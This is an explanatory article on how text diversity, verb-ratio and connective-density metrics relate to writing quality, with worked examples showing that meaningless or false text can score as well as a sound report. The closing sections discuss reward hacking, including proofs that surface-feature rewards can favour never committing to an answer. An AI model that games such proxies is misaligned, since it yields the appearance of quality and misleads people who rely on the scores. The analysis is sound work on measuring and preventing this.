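Sentence-BERT is one of several scores that use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a sentence, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A simple diversity score is the average distance between all pairs of sentences in a set. Another, the Chamfer distance, averages each sentence's distance to its nearest neighbour, so near-duplicates lower it.

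*The Vendi Score* (2022) proposed a score that can be read as the effective number of different items in a set. The method builds a table of how similar each pair of n items is, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. It divides the table by n and computes its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σλᵢ log λᵢ). Four identical sentences have the eigenvalues 1, 0, 0 and 0 and score 1. Four completely different ones have four eigenvalues of 1/4 and score 4, while two pairs of identical sentences score 2.

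The kind of diversity a Vendi score measures depends on the similarity function the user chooses. With shared n-grams it measures variety of wording, like self-BLEU, and with embeddings it comes closer to measuring variety of meaning. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting q, called the order. Low values give more weight to rare items, and an infinite q makes the score depend only on the largest eigenvalue, which is useful for finding duplicates. The paper recommends pairing a Vendi score with a separate measure of quality, which matters for nonsense because four senseless sentences can be very different from one another.

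### Sound, nonsensical and shuffled sentences

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested 12 diversity metrics on good and bad sentences. They mainly used CommonGen, a task in which a model must write sentences about an everyday scene using a few given words, such as "dog", "throw", "frisbee" and "catch". Three models wrote four sentences for each of 1,497 groups of words.

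They made less diverse versions of these sound sets by replacing some sentences with paraphrases of the others. They also made three kinds of bad sets. For the first, they asked the models for grammatical nonsense, such as a dog that throws a party where frisbees are guests. For the second, they shuffled the nouns and pronouns within each sound sentence. For the third, they shuffled all the words, as in "catches I dog frisbee it throw the the after."

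The table shows the average scores for the sets based on GPT-4-turbo's sentences. Zhang and colleagues reversed self-BLEU, so a higher number means more diversity in every column. The Vendi Score here uses embeddings and an order of 0.5.

| Set of four sentences | Distinct-4 | Self-BLEU-3, reversed | Chamfer | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 93.0 | 79.5 | 20.1 | 2.67 |
| Sound, one paraphrase | 90.6 | 73.4 | 12.4 | 2.35 |
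| Sound, two pairs of paraphrases | 90.9 | 64.2 | 3.1 | 2.08 |
| Sound, three versions of one sentence | 89.9 | 63.3 | 9.5 | 2.08 |
| Nonsensical | 90.3 | 81.0 | 35.2 | 2.59 |
| Nouns shuffled | 98.1 | 89.1 | 22.5 | 2.77 |
| All words shuffled | 99.9 | 96.8 | 21.3 | 2.72 |

Distinct-4 and self-BLEU both gave their best scores to the sentences with all their words shuffled. Paraphrasing lowered distinct-4 by only about three points, so a low distinct-4 score would be a weak sign that a set repeats the same idea in different words. The embedding scores changed much more with paraphrasing, but they didn't reliably penalize nonsense either. The Chamfer distance was highest for the nonsensical sets, and the Vendi Score was slightly higher for both kinds of shuffled sentences than for coherent ones.

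Zhang and colleagues then checked the metrics' rankings against ratings from the language model GPT-4o. It rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5, and they averaged five ratings. When they had first asked it to pick the more diverse of two sets, it chose the second one 87% of the time, whatever the order. To check the ratings, they had five people with linguistic training compare 70 pairs of sets. GPT-4o agreed with these people 80.6% of the time on average, though they agreed only moderately with one another.

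A metric's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it matched GPT-4o's choice of the more diverse set. Each pair contained either two sound sets (including the paraphrased sets) or two bad ones, and the results for the three kinds of bad set are combined. The first seven metrics in the table are form-based, meaning they compare wording, and the last five use embeddings.

| Accuracy (%) | Sound: GPT-4-turbo | Sound: Qwen2.5-14B | Sound: Llama3.1-8B | Bad: GPT-4-turbo | Bad: Qwen2.5-14B | Bad: Llama3.1-8B |
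|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU-3 | 73.5 | 68.4 | 66.6 | 27.6 | 35.3 | 39.8 |
| Self-BLEU-4 | 72.0 | 67.1 | 64.3 | 30.0 | 38.7 | 42.5 |
| Vendi, n-grams, q = 0.5 | 73.7 | 69.7 | 66.5 | 28.8 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| Vendi, n-grams, q = 1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 66.6 | 28.8 | 47.6 | 46.8 |
| Vendi, n-grams, q = ∞ | 71.0 | 69.7 | 67.0 | 27.8 | 48.0 | 46.8 |
| Distinct-4 | 61.7 | 58.6 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 79.4 | 66.6 |
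| Entropy-2 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 88.5 | 74.4 |
| Chamfer | 80.2 | 67.5 | 73.6 | 80.8 | 88.9 | 70.4 |
| Average cosine distance | 72.3 | 71.7 | 74.4 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 69.6 |
| Vendi, embeddings, q = 0.5 | 80.2 | 72.3 | 76.9 | 81.1 | 88.2 | 69.8 |
| Vendi, embeddings, q = 1 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 76.9 | 80.6 | 88.1 | 69.5 |
| Vendi, embeddings, q = ∞ | 71.2 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 80.7 | 87.3 | 69.6 |

Several form-based metrics did well on sentences that made sense. Self-BLEU-3 scored 73.5% on GPT-4-turbo's sets, slightly above average cosine distance, and it beat the Chamfer distance on Qwen's sets. On a second task, ComVE, which asks for reasons an absurd statement makes no sense, self-BLEU-3 scored 77.3% on existing model outputs, and the best embedding-based metric scored 77.4%. A developer who already knows that the outputs are good can therefore learn something from comparing their wording.

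On bad sentences, self-BLEU and the n-gram versions of the Vendi Score agreed with GPT-4o less than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. Distinct-4 and Entropy-2, which measures how evenly a text uses its different bigrams, agreed with it more often on bad sets than on sound ones. That doesn't show that either metric can detect nonsense, because no pair contained both a sound and a bad set. A metric could reach 100% on this test and still rank every shuffled set above every sensible one.

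The human check covered only sound sets, so the accuracies for bad ones depend only on GPT-4o's judgments. GPT-4o was also instructed to consider common sense, which none of the metrics do. The advantage of embeddings may not carry over to other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues made nonsensical and shuffled versions of ComVE answers, all 12 metrics scored below 40%, with 29.3% for distinct-4 and 38.8% for the best embedding metric. They conclude that evaluations of diversity should always evaluate quality too.

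### Diversity within one text and across many

A text can use varied wording and still be almost identical to many others. Li and colleagues pooled all of a system's replies before counting, because "I don't know" contains three different words and would get a perfect score on its own. A distinct-n score for a single essay or report measures only how much that document repeats its own phrases.

Boilerplate can score very high on distinct-n when each text is measured separately and very low when the texts are pooled. Suppose ten companies print passage B in their annual reports. Each copy has a distinct-2 of 1.00, but the ten copies together contain 260 bigrams, of which only 26 are different, so their combined distinct-2 is 0.10.

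File compression is a faster way to find such repetition. Programs like gzip replace a repeated string with a short reference to the earlier copy, so repetitive files shrink more. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, and a higher ratio means less diversity. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* joined each model's outputs into one file and found that this ratio captured most of the information in slower n-gram scores. The paper also tested a self-repetition score, which takes each four-word sequence in an output and counts how many other outputs contain it.

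The study compared journalists' summaries of 500 news articles with summaries by six language models. Longer texts compress better, so it cut each article's summaries to the length of the shortest. The journalists' summaries then had a compression ratio of 2.19, while the models' ranged from 2.29 to 2.96. On a second set of news articles, two of the models scored slightly better than the human writers.

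Replacing each word with its part-of-speech tag before compressing gave a more consistent result. On both sets of articles, all six models reused grammatical patterns more than the journalists did. The study also looked for models whose summaries were less diverse than longer human texts, a difference that length could not explain. On the first set of articles, the part-of-speech ratio showed the most such cases, and moving-average TTR (MATTR) showed none.

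Compressing the tags is useful because a writer can change every word of a stock sentence and keep its structure. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) look for these structures directly. A syntactic template is a sequence of part-of-speech tags, four to eight long in their study, that recurs often in a collection. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow the same template but share only the word "a". They share no bigram, so distinct-2 treats them as entirely different. Replacing words with synonyms raises every vocabulary score but leaves a template intact as long as the new words have the same tags.

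Shaib and colleagues had the model OLMo-7B summarize film reviews. Under every sampling setting they used, 95.8% to 97.8% of the summaries contained at least one template of six tags. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 0.95 made almost no difference, so the settings developers use to vary wording did little to vary sentence patterns. Across several tasks, models used templates more often than human writers did. About 76% of the models' templates also occurred in a sample of training data, compared with 35% of those in human texts.

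A high compression ratio or template rate doesn't prove that a text is empty. Maintenance logs, weather reports and laboratory results repeat the same sentence patterns, which makes a changed number easier to find. These measures can also miss generated nonsense. Random words compress poorly, and a program that fills many different sentence patterns with unrelated words would produce few exact repeats.

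## Verb ratios and connective density

The verb ratio is the share of a text's tokens that a part-of-speech tagger labels as verbs. Verbs report actions and events, so it is natural to expect that a lot happens in a text with many verbs. Connective density is the number of connectives, such as "because" and "therefore", per 100 or 1,000 tokens. It relies on a similar idea about reasoning, that a writer who explains things will probably need such words.

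Passage A, the report on the pump, has 6 verbs in 27 tokens, a verb ratio of 0.22. Passage B, the empty one, has 12 verbs and a ratio of 0.44. The gap in connectives is wider. Passage A has one (3.7 per 100 tokens) and passage B has seven (25.9 per 100).

### How a tagger produces a verb ratio

A tagger splits the text into tokens and labels each one with its most likely part of speech, based on the word and its neighbours. In Passage B, the tagger has to decide whether "results", "matter", "count", "progress", "stops" and "means" are nouns or verbs, since each could be either. The program then divides the number of verb labels by the number of tokens.

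Different rules for what counts as a verb would change the passages' scores but not their order. If a tagger labelled "moving", "advancing" and "succeeding" as nouns, passage B would have nine verbs and a ratio of 0.33, still 1.5 times passage A's. Some programs calculate verb density sentence by sentence, as *Towards a Linguistic Evaluation of Narratives* (Maisto, 2026) does for one of its 33 features for judging stories. Averaged over sentences, passage A scores 0.26 and passage B 0.46.

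A verb ratio mostly measures how short the clauses are. Nearly every English clause needs a verb, and adding other words usually lowers the ratio. "The pump failed" has one verb in three words, a ratio of 0.33. Adding "at noon" specifies when it failed but lowers the ratio to 0.20. Clauses like "it stops" and "outcomes count" have a ratio of 0.50 because they contain no such details.

Liu and colleagues, who compiled the ArguGPT essays, measured words per clause, which is roughly the inverse of a verb ratio. They counted as a clause anything with a subject and a finite verb (a verb with a tense, such as "failed"). Among the human essays, those with higher grades had longer clauses. A verb ratio would therefore probably have ranked the weakest essays highest, unless the better writers used enough additional infinitives and -ing forms to offset the difference. The two strongest models, text-davinci-003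 and gpt-3.5-turbo, wrote longer clauses than even the best learners.

### Lexical density, verb variation and idea density

Several other scores, including lexical density, depend on the same tags. Lexical density is the share of words in a text that are lexical. Liu and colleagues count nouns, adjectives, main verbs and adverbs formed from adjectives as lexical, but not words like "the", "of" and "will". Passage A, with nine nouns and four main verbs, scores 0.48, while Passage B, with four nouns and 11 main verbs, scores 0.56.

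Verb variation applies the type-token ratio to verbs alone. Neither passage repeats a main verb, so both score 1.00. Corrected verb variation, which adjusts for length as corrected TTR does, is 2.35 for passage B and 1.41 for passage A, only because B has more verbs.

Liu and colleagues also measured verb sophistication, which depends on how many verbs fall outside the 2,000 most frequent words in a collection of American English. Changing "stops" to "ceases" in passage B would probably raise that score.

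Some evidence from the same essays suggests that lexical density is a poor guide to content. Text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo used a larger share of lexical words than the human writers did. Liu and colleagues asked 43 English instructors to tell human essays from machine ones and, after seeing the answers, to describe the machine essays. The instructors often said that the opinions were very general, rarely went into detail and offered little real insight. Their comments show that teachers can find a text vague even when it is full of nouns and verbs. But they were describing essays by several models, including weaker ones, so the essays with the highest lexical density weren't necessarily the emptiest.

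Propositional idea density is the metric that comes closest to being presented as a measure of content. Psychologists who study reading use "proposition" for a unit of meaning consisting of a predicate and the things it applies to. "Ana freed the valve at two" contains two propositions, that Ana freed the valve and that this happened at two. Listing propositions by hand is slow, so programs estimate the density by counting each verb, adjective, adverb, preposition and conjunction as one proposition and dividing the total by the number of words. In the sentence about Ana, a program would count "freed" and "at", which gives the correct total of two propositions.

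Passage A has six verbs, three prepositions and a conjunction, which count as ten "ideas" and give a density of 0.37. Passage B has 12 verbs, seven connectives and two other adverbs, "forward" and "still", which count as 21 ideas and give a density of 0.78. Programs usually make corrections, such as not counting an auxiliary as a separate idea, but that only lowers the densities to 0.33 and 0.74.

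| Measure | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Verb ratio | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Lexical density | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Verb variation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Corrected verb variation | 1.41 | 2.35 |
| Idea density, simple count | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Words per verb | 4.50 | 2.25 |

The estimate fails for passage B because it treats every predicate as a new idea. "Results matter because outcomes count" scores as three ideas, one each for "matter", "because" and "count", although "outcomes count" only restates "results matter".

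The same trick works on an informative text. Adding "It matters because it counts" to the end of passage A gives the mechanic no new information about the pump. But because the sentence has two verbs and a conjunction in five words, it raises the passage's verb ratio from 0.22 to 0.25, its idea density from 0.37 to 0.41 and its connective density from 3.7 to 6.3 per 100 tokens.

Words per verb, the last row of the table, is the inverse of the verb ratio. Li, Qin and Liu Sheng used it as their measure of "information density", and passage A scores higher on it. Idea density and information density are both supposed to show how much information a text packs in, but adding verbs raises idea density and lowers information density. Neither is reliable. "There was a failure of the pump at noon" reports the same event as "The pump failed at noon", but it has nine words per verb instead of five.

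### Counting connectives from a list

Tools such as Coh-Metrix and TAACO (the Tool for the Automatic Analysis of Cohesion) compare the words and phrases of a text with lists of connectives, count the matches in each class, and adjust for the length of the text. *Exploring relationships between automated and human evaluations of L2 texts* (Matthews and Wijeyewardene, 2018) describes five classes of connectives in Coh-Metrix. Coh-Metrix also separates positive connectives, such as "also" and "moreover", from negative ones, such as "but" and "however". The table gives the paper's examples for each class and sorts the connectives of the two passages by meaning.

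| Class | Examples | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | because, so | none | therefore, because, thus |
| Logical | or, and | and | and |
| Contrastive | although, whereas | none | however, while |
| Temporal | first, until | none | until |
| Additive | moreover, and | and | and |

Passage B has at least one connective from every class, so it would also score higher on a metric that measured how balanced the mix was. "And" belongs to two classes, so adding up the class totals would count it twice. Matching words against a list, without further rules, also doesn't distinguish between different uses of the same word. "While" signals a contrast in passage B but often refers to time, and "first" may be a connective or an adjective, as in "the first valve".

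*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a connective used without the causal relation it signals. Asked what it liked to do in summer, BabyLlama, a small language model trained on a limited amount of text, wrote, "The months are hotter and colder. So, the months are longer". "So" is a standard example of a causal connective, and a program that counts connectives would count it here, even though nothing in the first sentence makes the months longer.

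Lists also miss explanations that use other words. Passage A identifies the valve as the cause of the failure, but it does so with the noun "cause", so its count of causal connectives is zero. A writer could make the reasoning more explicit:

> The pump failed at noon because the valve on it had jammed. Ana freed the valve at two, and therefore the pump restarted.

This version has three connectives in 23 tokens, or 13.0 per 100, and many readers would prefer it to the original. Here the score rises as the text improves. But if the writer had put "because" in the wrong place and reported that the valve jammed because the pump failed, the connective count would be the same and the mechanic would look for the wrong fault.

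About one word in four in passage B is a connective, a density that few real texts come close to. Ordinary essays differ less in connective density, and we need data to determine whether those differences are related to quality.

### The debate over cohesion and coherence

Linguists argued about this before anyone used connective counts to judge language models. In *Cohesion in English* (1976), M. A. K. Halliday and Ruqaiya Hasan described how the sentences of a text connect to each other. Their basic unit was the cohesive tie. *The Cohesion Concept's Relationship to the Coherence of Text* (Tierney and Mosenthal, 1981) defines it as a link between an element in one sentence and the element it presupposes in another. In "The valve had jammed. Ana freed it", the word "it" presupposes "the valve".

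Halliday and Hasan sorted cohesive ties into five kinds. Reference covers pronouns such as "it". Substitution uses a stand-in word, as in "a new one", and ellipsis omits words that the reader can supply. Conjunction covers connectives, and lexical cohesion comes from repeated or related words. Because researchers can identify and count these ties, the system looked like a way to measure coherence.

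*Coherence, pseudo-coherence, and non-coherence* (Enkvist, 1978) gives the best-known counterexample. The example text starts with someone buying a Ford, then mentions a black car in which President Wilson rode through Paris. The word "black" leads to Black English, which people have discussed, and "discussed" leads to discussions between presidents that ended last week. The text then moves from the week to its days, to a cat that the writer feeds every day, and finally to the number of letters in "mat". Nearly every sentence picks up a word from the one before, but the text as a whole has no topic.

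Enkvist's text contains hardly any connectives, so it would score low on a connective count. It would still score well on a program that checks whether neighbouring sentences share words, the other main way of measuring cohesion.

In *Cohesion Is Not Coherence*, Carrell (1982) criticized the use of cohesion as a measure of coherence. She drew on schema theory, which holds that readers understand a text by fitting it to what they already know, so coherence depends on the reader's knowledge as well as the words. People can follow "The pump failed. Ana fetched a wrench" because they know what wrenches are for, and a list of the text's cohesive ties would not include that knowledge.

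The linguists Morgan and Sellner, whom Tierney and Mosenthal quote, made a related point about cause and effect. A coherent biography of Churchill will keep using "Churchill", "he" and "his" because Churchill is its subject. The repeated words result from the coherent content, so adding more of them would not make a text coherent. Interpreting a pronoun also depends on the text making sense, because a reader decides that "it" means the valve by assuming that the second sentence continues the first.

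This argument also explains why cohesion counts can look useful in a sample of honest writing. If writing coherently tends to produce cohesive ties, the two will be correlated as long as nobody produces the ties by other means.

Cohesion has two good defences. First, Halliday and Hasan did not treat ties as sufficient. They held that a text must also fit the situation in which it is used, and it is hard to think of a situation that Enkvist's text would fit. Second, Hasan later proposed a stricter standard, "cohesive harmony", based on whether chains of related words interact throughout a text rather than on how many ties it has. Enkvist's text would do badly on this standard because most of its subjects disappear after a sentence or two.

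Passage B might score quite well on cohesive harmony, though. "Results" and "outcomes" belong to one chain, "matter" and "count" belong to another, and "results" relates to "matter" as "outcomes" relates to "count". A text that keeps restating the same claim will have chains that interact in this way. Cohesive harmony is therefore a better test for text that wanders than for text that says nothing new.

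McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy (2010), in *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, review evidence from reading experiments that more cohesive texts are easier for many people to understand, especially people who know little about the subject. Someone who doesn't know that a jammed valve can stop a pump needs the "because" in "the pump stopped because the valve jammed". Readers who know more can infer the connection themselves, and they sometimes understand and remember more when they have to. The best number of connectives therefore depends partly on the reader, and a program that analyzes only the text has no information about the reader.

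### Do better essays contain more connectives?

Tierney and Mosenthal ran an early test with 12 high school seniors. Each student wrote a biography of the novelist Nathaniel Hawthorne and an essay on evil in his work. Everyone worked from the same outlines, which kept the content and structure roughly constant. Six students had watched a filmstrip about Hawthorne beforehand, and the other six had watched one about Henry David Thoreau. Three college rhetoric teachers then ranked the 24 essays for coherence, separately for each topic.

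The essays averaged 310 words and 92 cohesive ties. The use of ties depended strongly on the topic. In the biographies, 67% of the conjunctive ties were time expressions such as "after college", while in the essays on evil, 75% were phrases such as "in his novels". Tierney and Mosenthal used a broad definition of conjunction that includes such phrases. A count of one class of connective may therefore reflect a text's topic more than its quality.

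The counts did not predict which essays the teachers found coherent. The share of ties that referred to Hawthorne correlated at −0.47 with the coherence rankings of the biographies and at −0.14 with those of the essays on evil. The top essays used a slightly wider mix of conjunctive ties, but in the biographies the difference was usually a single expression, and Tierney and Mosenthal gave it little weight. Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter more, since students who had seen the Hawthorne filmstrip wrote all five top-ranked essays on evil.

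This was a very small study. The teachers disagreed too much to rank two of the essays on each topic, which left ten. With ten essays, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Later studies used more essays and automated the counting. McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy analysed 120 argumentative essays by American undergraduates, which expert raters had scored from 1 to 6. They tested 26 Coh-Metrix measures of cohesion, including connectives and word overlap. None correlated with the ratings or differed between the high-rated and low-rated essays. The best predictors of a high rating were more words before the main verb, higher lexical diversity as measured by MTLD, and less frequent words, all of which usually make a text harder to read.

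An overall grade covers much more than coherence, so connectives might still have predicted coherence alone. *Cohesion, Coherence, and Expert Evaluations of Writing Proficiency* (Crossley and McNamara, 2010) tested this on 184 essays from the same university, including 100 from the earlier study. Two experienced composition teachers rated each essay's overall quality and 14 of its features, including "reader orientation", defined as overall coherence and ease of understanding.

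Rated coherence correlated with the overall score at 0.80, more strongly than any of the other 13 features. But essays with more cohesive devices tended to get lower coherence ratings. This was true of positive temporal connectives, words that introduce causes, and overlap between sentences. The exception was subordinating conjunctions such as "until", "though" and "since", which were associated with higher ratings. Measures of logical operators and lexical diversity had no significant relationship with the ratings.

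The same teachers rated both coherence and overall quality, so a teacher who liked an essay may have marked it up on both, which would inflate the figure of 0.80. The two teachers agreed only weakly about coherence, with a correlation of 0.37. No program can match human ratings closely when the ratings themselves vary this much, but random disagreement would only move a correlation towards zero, not turn a positive one negative.

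Crossley and McNamara's explanation draws on the reading experiments. The essay topics were equality, television and creativity, and an experienced teacher can follow an undergraduate's argument about television without help, so explicit links may be unnecessary or even distracting. Weaker writers may also add connectives to cover gaps in their reasoning, though the correlations alone cannot show this.

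Results from essays by learners of English are more mixed. Matthews and Wijeyewardene studied 104 essays on youth employment, which Chinese university students wrote in 40 minutes. The essays were all 250 to 350 words long, so length could have little effect. Two assessors, each with over 30 years of experience, marked them on coherence and cohesion, vocabulary, grammar and how well the students did the task. The assessors' total scores correlated at 0.76, much better agreement than in the American study.

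None of the six connective measures correlated significantly with the total scores. With 104 essays, a correlation of about 0.19 would have been significant, so any relationship was probably weak. Nine of the ten word overlap measures, however, had significant positive correlations, from 0.24 to 0.33. The highest was for argument overlap, the tendency of sentences to share nouns and pronouns.

The type-token ratio of content words, by contrast, correlated with the scores at −0.28. Essays that repeated more of their content words tended to get higher marks, the opposite of what someone using lexical diversity as a quality score would expect. The ratio also correlated with argument overlap at −0.53, since a writer who keeps mentioning the same things will repeat the words for them.

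Overlap is also one of the few surface measures on which passage A scores higher than passage B. Each pair of neighbouring sentences in passage A shares a noun, either "pump" or "valve", while the two sentences of passage B share none. But a writer could easily remove this advantage by repeating "success" in every sentence of an empty text. Even in the honest essays, argument overlap explained only about 11% of the variation in scores. Adding the number of second-person pronouns, which was associated with lower marks, raised this to about 15%. Matthews and Wijeyewardene concluded that using such measures for high-stakes assessment was "clearly untenable", although they saw some value in them for teaching.

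Other studies that they and McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy review found positive results. Liu and Braine (2005) found that, among 50 students at a Chinese university, those who used more cohesive devices got higher composition scores. Crossley, Kyle and McNamara (2016) found that automatic cohesion measures predicted 42% of the variation in human judgments of essays by advanced learners. But a 2012 study of school leavers in Hong Kong found that the more proficient writers used fewer cohesive devices, and a study of eight postgraduates in Thailand found no relationship between the cohesion of their essays and their tutors' comments.

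Some of the positive results concern cohesion in general and don't show that connectives alone predict anything. In another, Yang and Sun (2012) found that essay quality correlated with the *correct* use of cohesive devices. To count correct uses, someone has to read the two statements being connected and judge from their content whether the second follows from the first, contrasts with it or adds to it. Counting words from a list doesn't check this.

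The results therefore do not support a general rule that either more or fewer connectives mean better writing. The relationship changes with the writers, the task and the kind of cohesion. A developer using connective density as a quality score would need to check it against human ratings of the same kind of text, and that check would only cover writers who weren't trying to raise the score.

### Recent uses as quality measures

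Researchers still use these counts to judge quality. Automated essay scorers such as e-rater use discourse features, and some developers have rewarded reasoning models for using words like "wait" and "but". Two recent projects compare connective counts or other cohesion measures with human judgments.

Maisto evaluates stories using 33 features, including verb density and eight connective counts, which Maisto describes as a proxy for cohesion. The method compares a story's feature profile with those of 23 novels, from prize-winners such as *Beloved* to self-published romances, rather than assuming that more of a feature is better. In the most successful formula, a story scores well if its profile resembles those of the prize-winning novels more than those of the self-published ones and the bestsellers that critics disliked.

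Grouping the novels by their profiles separated the acclaimed ones from the rest, with two exceptions. One was Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, which won the Booker Prize but was grouped with two self-published books. Maisto attributes this partly to the book's first-person narration and notes that its connective frequencies were also unusual for a professionally edited novel.

Maisto then scored 1,056 short stories, 96 by people and the rest by language models. Human judges had rated the stories on six qualities, including coherence and engagement. The feature profiles had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the average ratings. In an earlier study of the same stories, the best language model used as a judge reached 0.25 and ChatGPT reached 0.18, though those models were from about 2023.

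The connective counts contributed little to this result. Maisto got a better fit to the human ratings by cutting the weight of six of the eight counts to a hundredth. Many stories were so short that they contained no connectives of a given class, and these zeros made different stories look alike. Removing the counts completely did not improve the fit further, so they may have carried a little information. Maisto chose the weights and the formula by testing alternatives against the same ratings, so the correlation would probably be lower on new stories. Among the rated stories, negative logical connectives were more common in the machine-written ones than in the human-written ones.

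Salhan and colleagues wanted to improve the replies in dialogue of small models trained on only 100 million words, about as much language as a child might encounter. They annotated transcripts of telephone conversations with the total number of connectives, separate counts for additive, adversative (contrasting) and causal ones, and several other measures, including type-token ratios and word overlap from TAACO. A larger model then rewrote the small models' replies to parts of these conversations, and the small models trained on the improved versions.

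Salhan and colleagues evaluated four of the resulting models by averaging automatic measures, including type-token ratio, repetition of verb tenses and word overlap. People also read dialogues between these models and the larger one and gave yes-or-no judgments on six qualities. Two of the four models passed on grammar and cohesion, and these two also had the highest automatic averages, 0.50 and 0.46 compared with 0.39 and 0.35. The averages therefore separated models that produced connected sentences from those that did not. But both of the higher-scoring models failed on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence.

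## Why these scores can rise without any content

A score can reflect content only if changing the content changes the score. The type-token ratio (TTR), distinct-n, the verb ratio and connective density can all stay the same when edits make a true report false or senseless.

### Changes that leave the score the same

TTR does not depend on word order, because moving words around does not change the number of tokens or types. Scrambling passage A, the report on the pump, left its TTR at 0.59 and raised its distinct-2, just as shuffling raised distinct-4 in the CommonGen experiment. A reordering can also be hard to notice. Swapping "noon" and "two" gives a fluent report in which Ana frees the valve two hours before the pump fails.

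TTR and distinct-n both stay the same under a one-for-one swap of word types, in which every occurrence of a word becomes the same new word and no two words become the same one. Exchanging "pump" and "valve" is the simplest case:

> The valve failed at noon. The cause was the pump on the valve. The pump had jammed. Ana freed the pump at two, and the valve restarted.

This report is false, and a mechanic who relied on it would take apart the wrong component. Swapping more of the words produces nonsense:

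> The treaty sneezed at dawn. The soup was the comet on the treaty. The comet had retired. Ana married the comet at six, and the treaty rhymed.

Both versions have the same TTR (0.59) and distinct-2 (0.85) as passage A. They also have the same verb ratio (0.22) and number of connectives per 100 tokens (3.7), because nouns replaced nouns, verbs replaced verbs and "and" stayed in place.

The proof takes two lines. Let s(w) be the word that replaces w.

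1. s(u) = s(v) exactly when u = v, so the number of types stays the same, as does the number of tokens.
2. Two n-grams match exactly when they match at every position, so by line 1 the number of different n-grams stays the same too.

Replacing each distinct word in passage A with a number, in order of first appearance, gives 1 2 3 4 5 1 6 7 1 8 9 1 2 1 8 10 11 12 13 1 8 4 14 15 1 2 16. A program could compute TTR, its length corrections and distinct-n from these numbers alone. It could not compute compression ratios, which depend on spelling, or scores based on embeddings.

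The verb ratio allows even looser changes, since any verb can replace any other:

> The pump restarted at noon because its valve had opened. Ana jammed the valve at two, and the pump failed.

Ana has gone from repairing the pump to sabotaging it, and the passage still has six verbs in 27 tokens.

Connective density doesn't change when one connective replaces another. If the last sentence of passage A read "Ana freed the valve at two, because the pump restarted", the density would be the same, but cause and effect would be reversed. Replacing "because" with "although" in "The pump failed because the valve jammed" also leaves the density unchanged. Counting each class of connective separately would detect the change to "although", but not a swap between "because" and "so", since both are causal.

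For any sensible text, there is therefore a senseless one with the same score, so searching only for a higher score does not favor sensible text. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, includes a related proof that when a reward depends on surface features and carries no penalty for abstaining, the best policy is never to commit to an answer.

### Why the scores track quality in honest writing

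Invariance shows that meaningless text can score well, but not how often people write such text. In ordinary writing, surface scores often rise with quality. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between word diversity and the proficiency levels of learners of French. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) reports correlations of 0.31 to 0.50 between human scores and the use of transition words and simple conjunctions, although longer essays also scored higher and have more room for such words.

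Averages over many studies are lower. The meta-analysis *L2 writing and its internal correlates* combined 103 studies of writing in a second or foreign language, with 15,537 participants. On average, lexical complexity correlated with writing performance at 0.295 and cohesion at 0.198, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in performance. Raters' judgments of particular qualities had much higher correlations, from 0.668 to 0.927, and content was among the strongest. This may be partly because a rater who likes an essay tends to score it higher on everything.

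The most likely explanation for these correlations is that honest writers have something to report and choose words to report it. A mechanic who found a jammed valve needs the words "jammed" and "valve", and one who worked out why the pump stopped will probably write "because". Ability also matters. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* attributes the link between length and grades to better students getting more done in the time allowed, which made their essays both longer and better. Writers' knowledge and skill therefore affect both the content and the surface features.

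The correlation depends on how people produced the texts as well as on the formula. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. It starts from a base policy, which is the ordinary behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing a proxy. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive the way they usually do.

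This definition places almost no limits on what the proxy does in situations the base policy rarely or never reaches. Suppose someone tests a metric on a thousand honest maintenance reports, none of which resembles the empty passage B. The correlation would be the same whether the metric gave passage B the lowest possible score or the highest.

Optimizing for these scores can produce meaningless text. Laidlaw and colleagues studied traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the training of a language model on human feedback. In all four, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy, but the correlation broke down when a program maximized the proxy, and the true reward fell below its starting level. They count an outcome as reward hacking only if the two were correlated at the start and the true reward ends up lower than under the base policy. They propose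 penalizing the system for moving away from the base policy, with a smaller penalty when the correlation is stronger.

### Four ways the relationship can break

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by what breaks the link between the proxy, M, and the goal, G.

Regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect proxy. In its simplest model, a text's score is its quality plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that raised the score. An editor who picks the report with the highest TTR out of a hundred may get one from a day when many different people happened to be on shift. If scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, a text that scores k standard deviations above average will, on average, be r × k standard deviations above average in quality. At the meta-analysis's correlation of 0.295 for lexical complexity, a text that scores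 two standard deviations above average would, on average, be about 0.6 standard deviations above average in quality.

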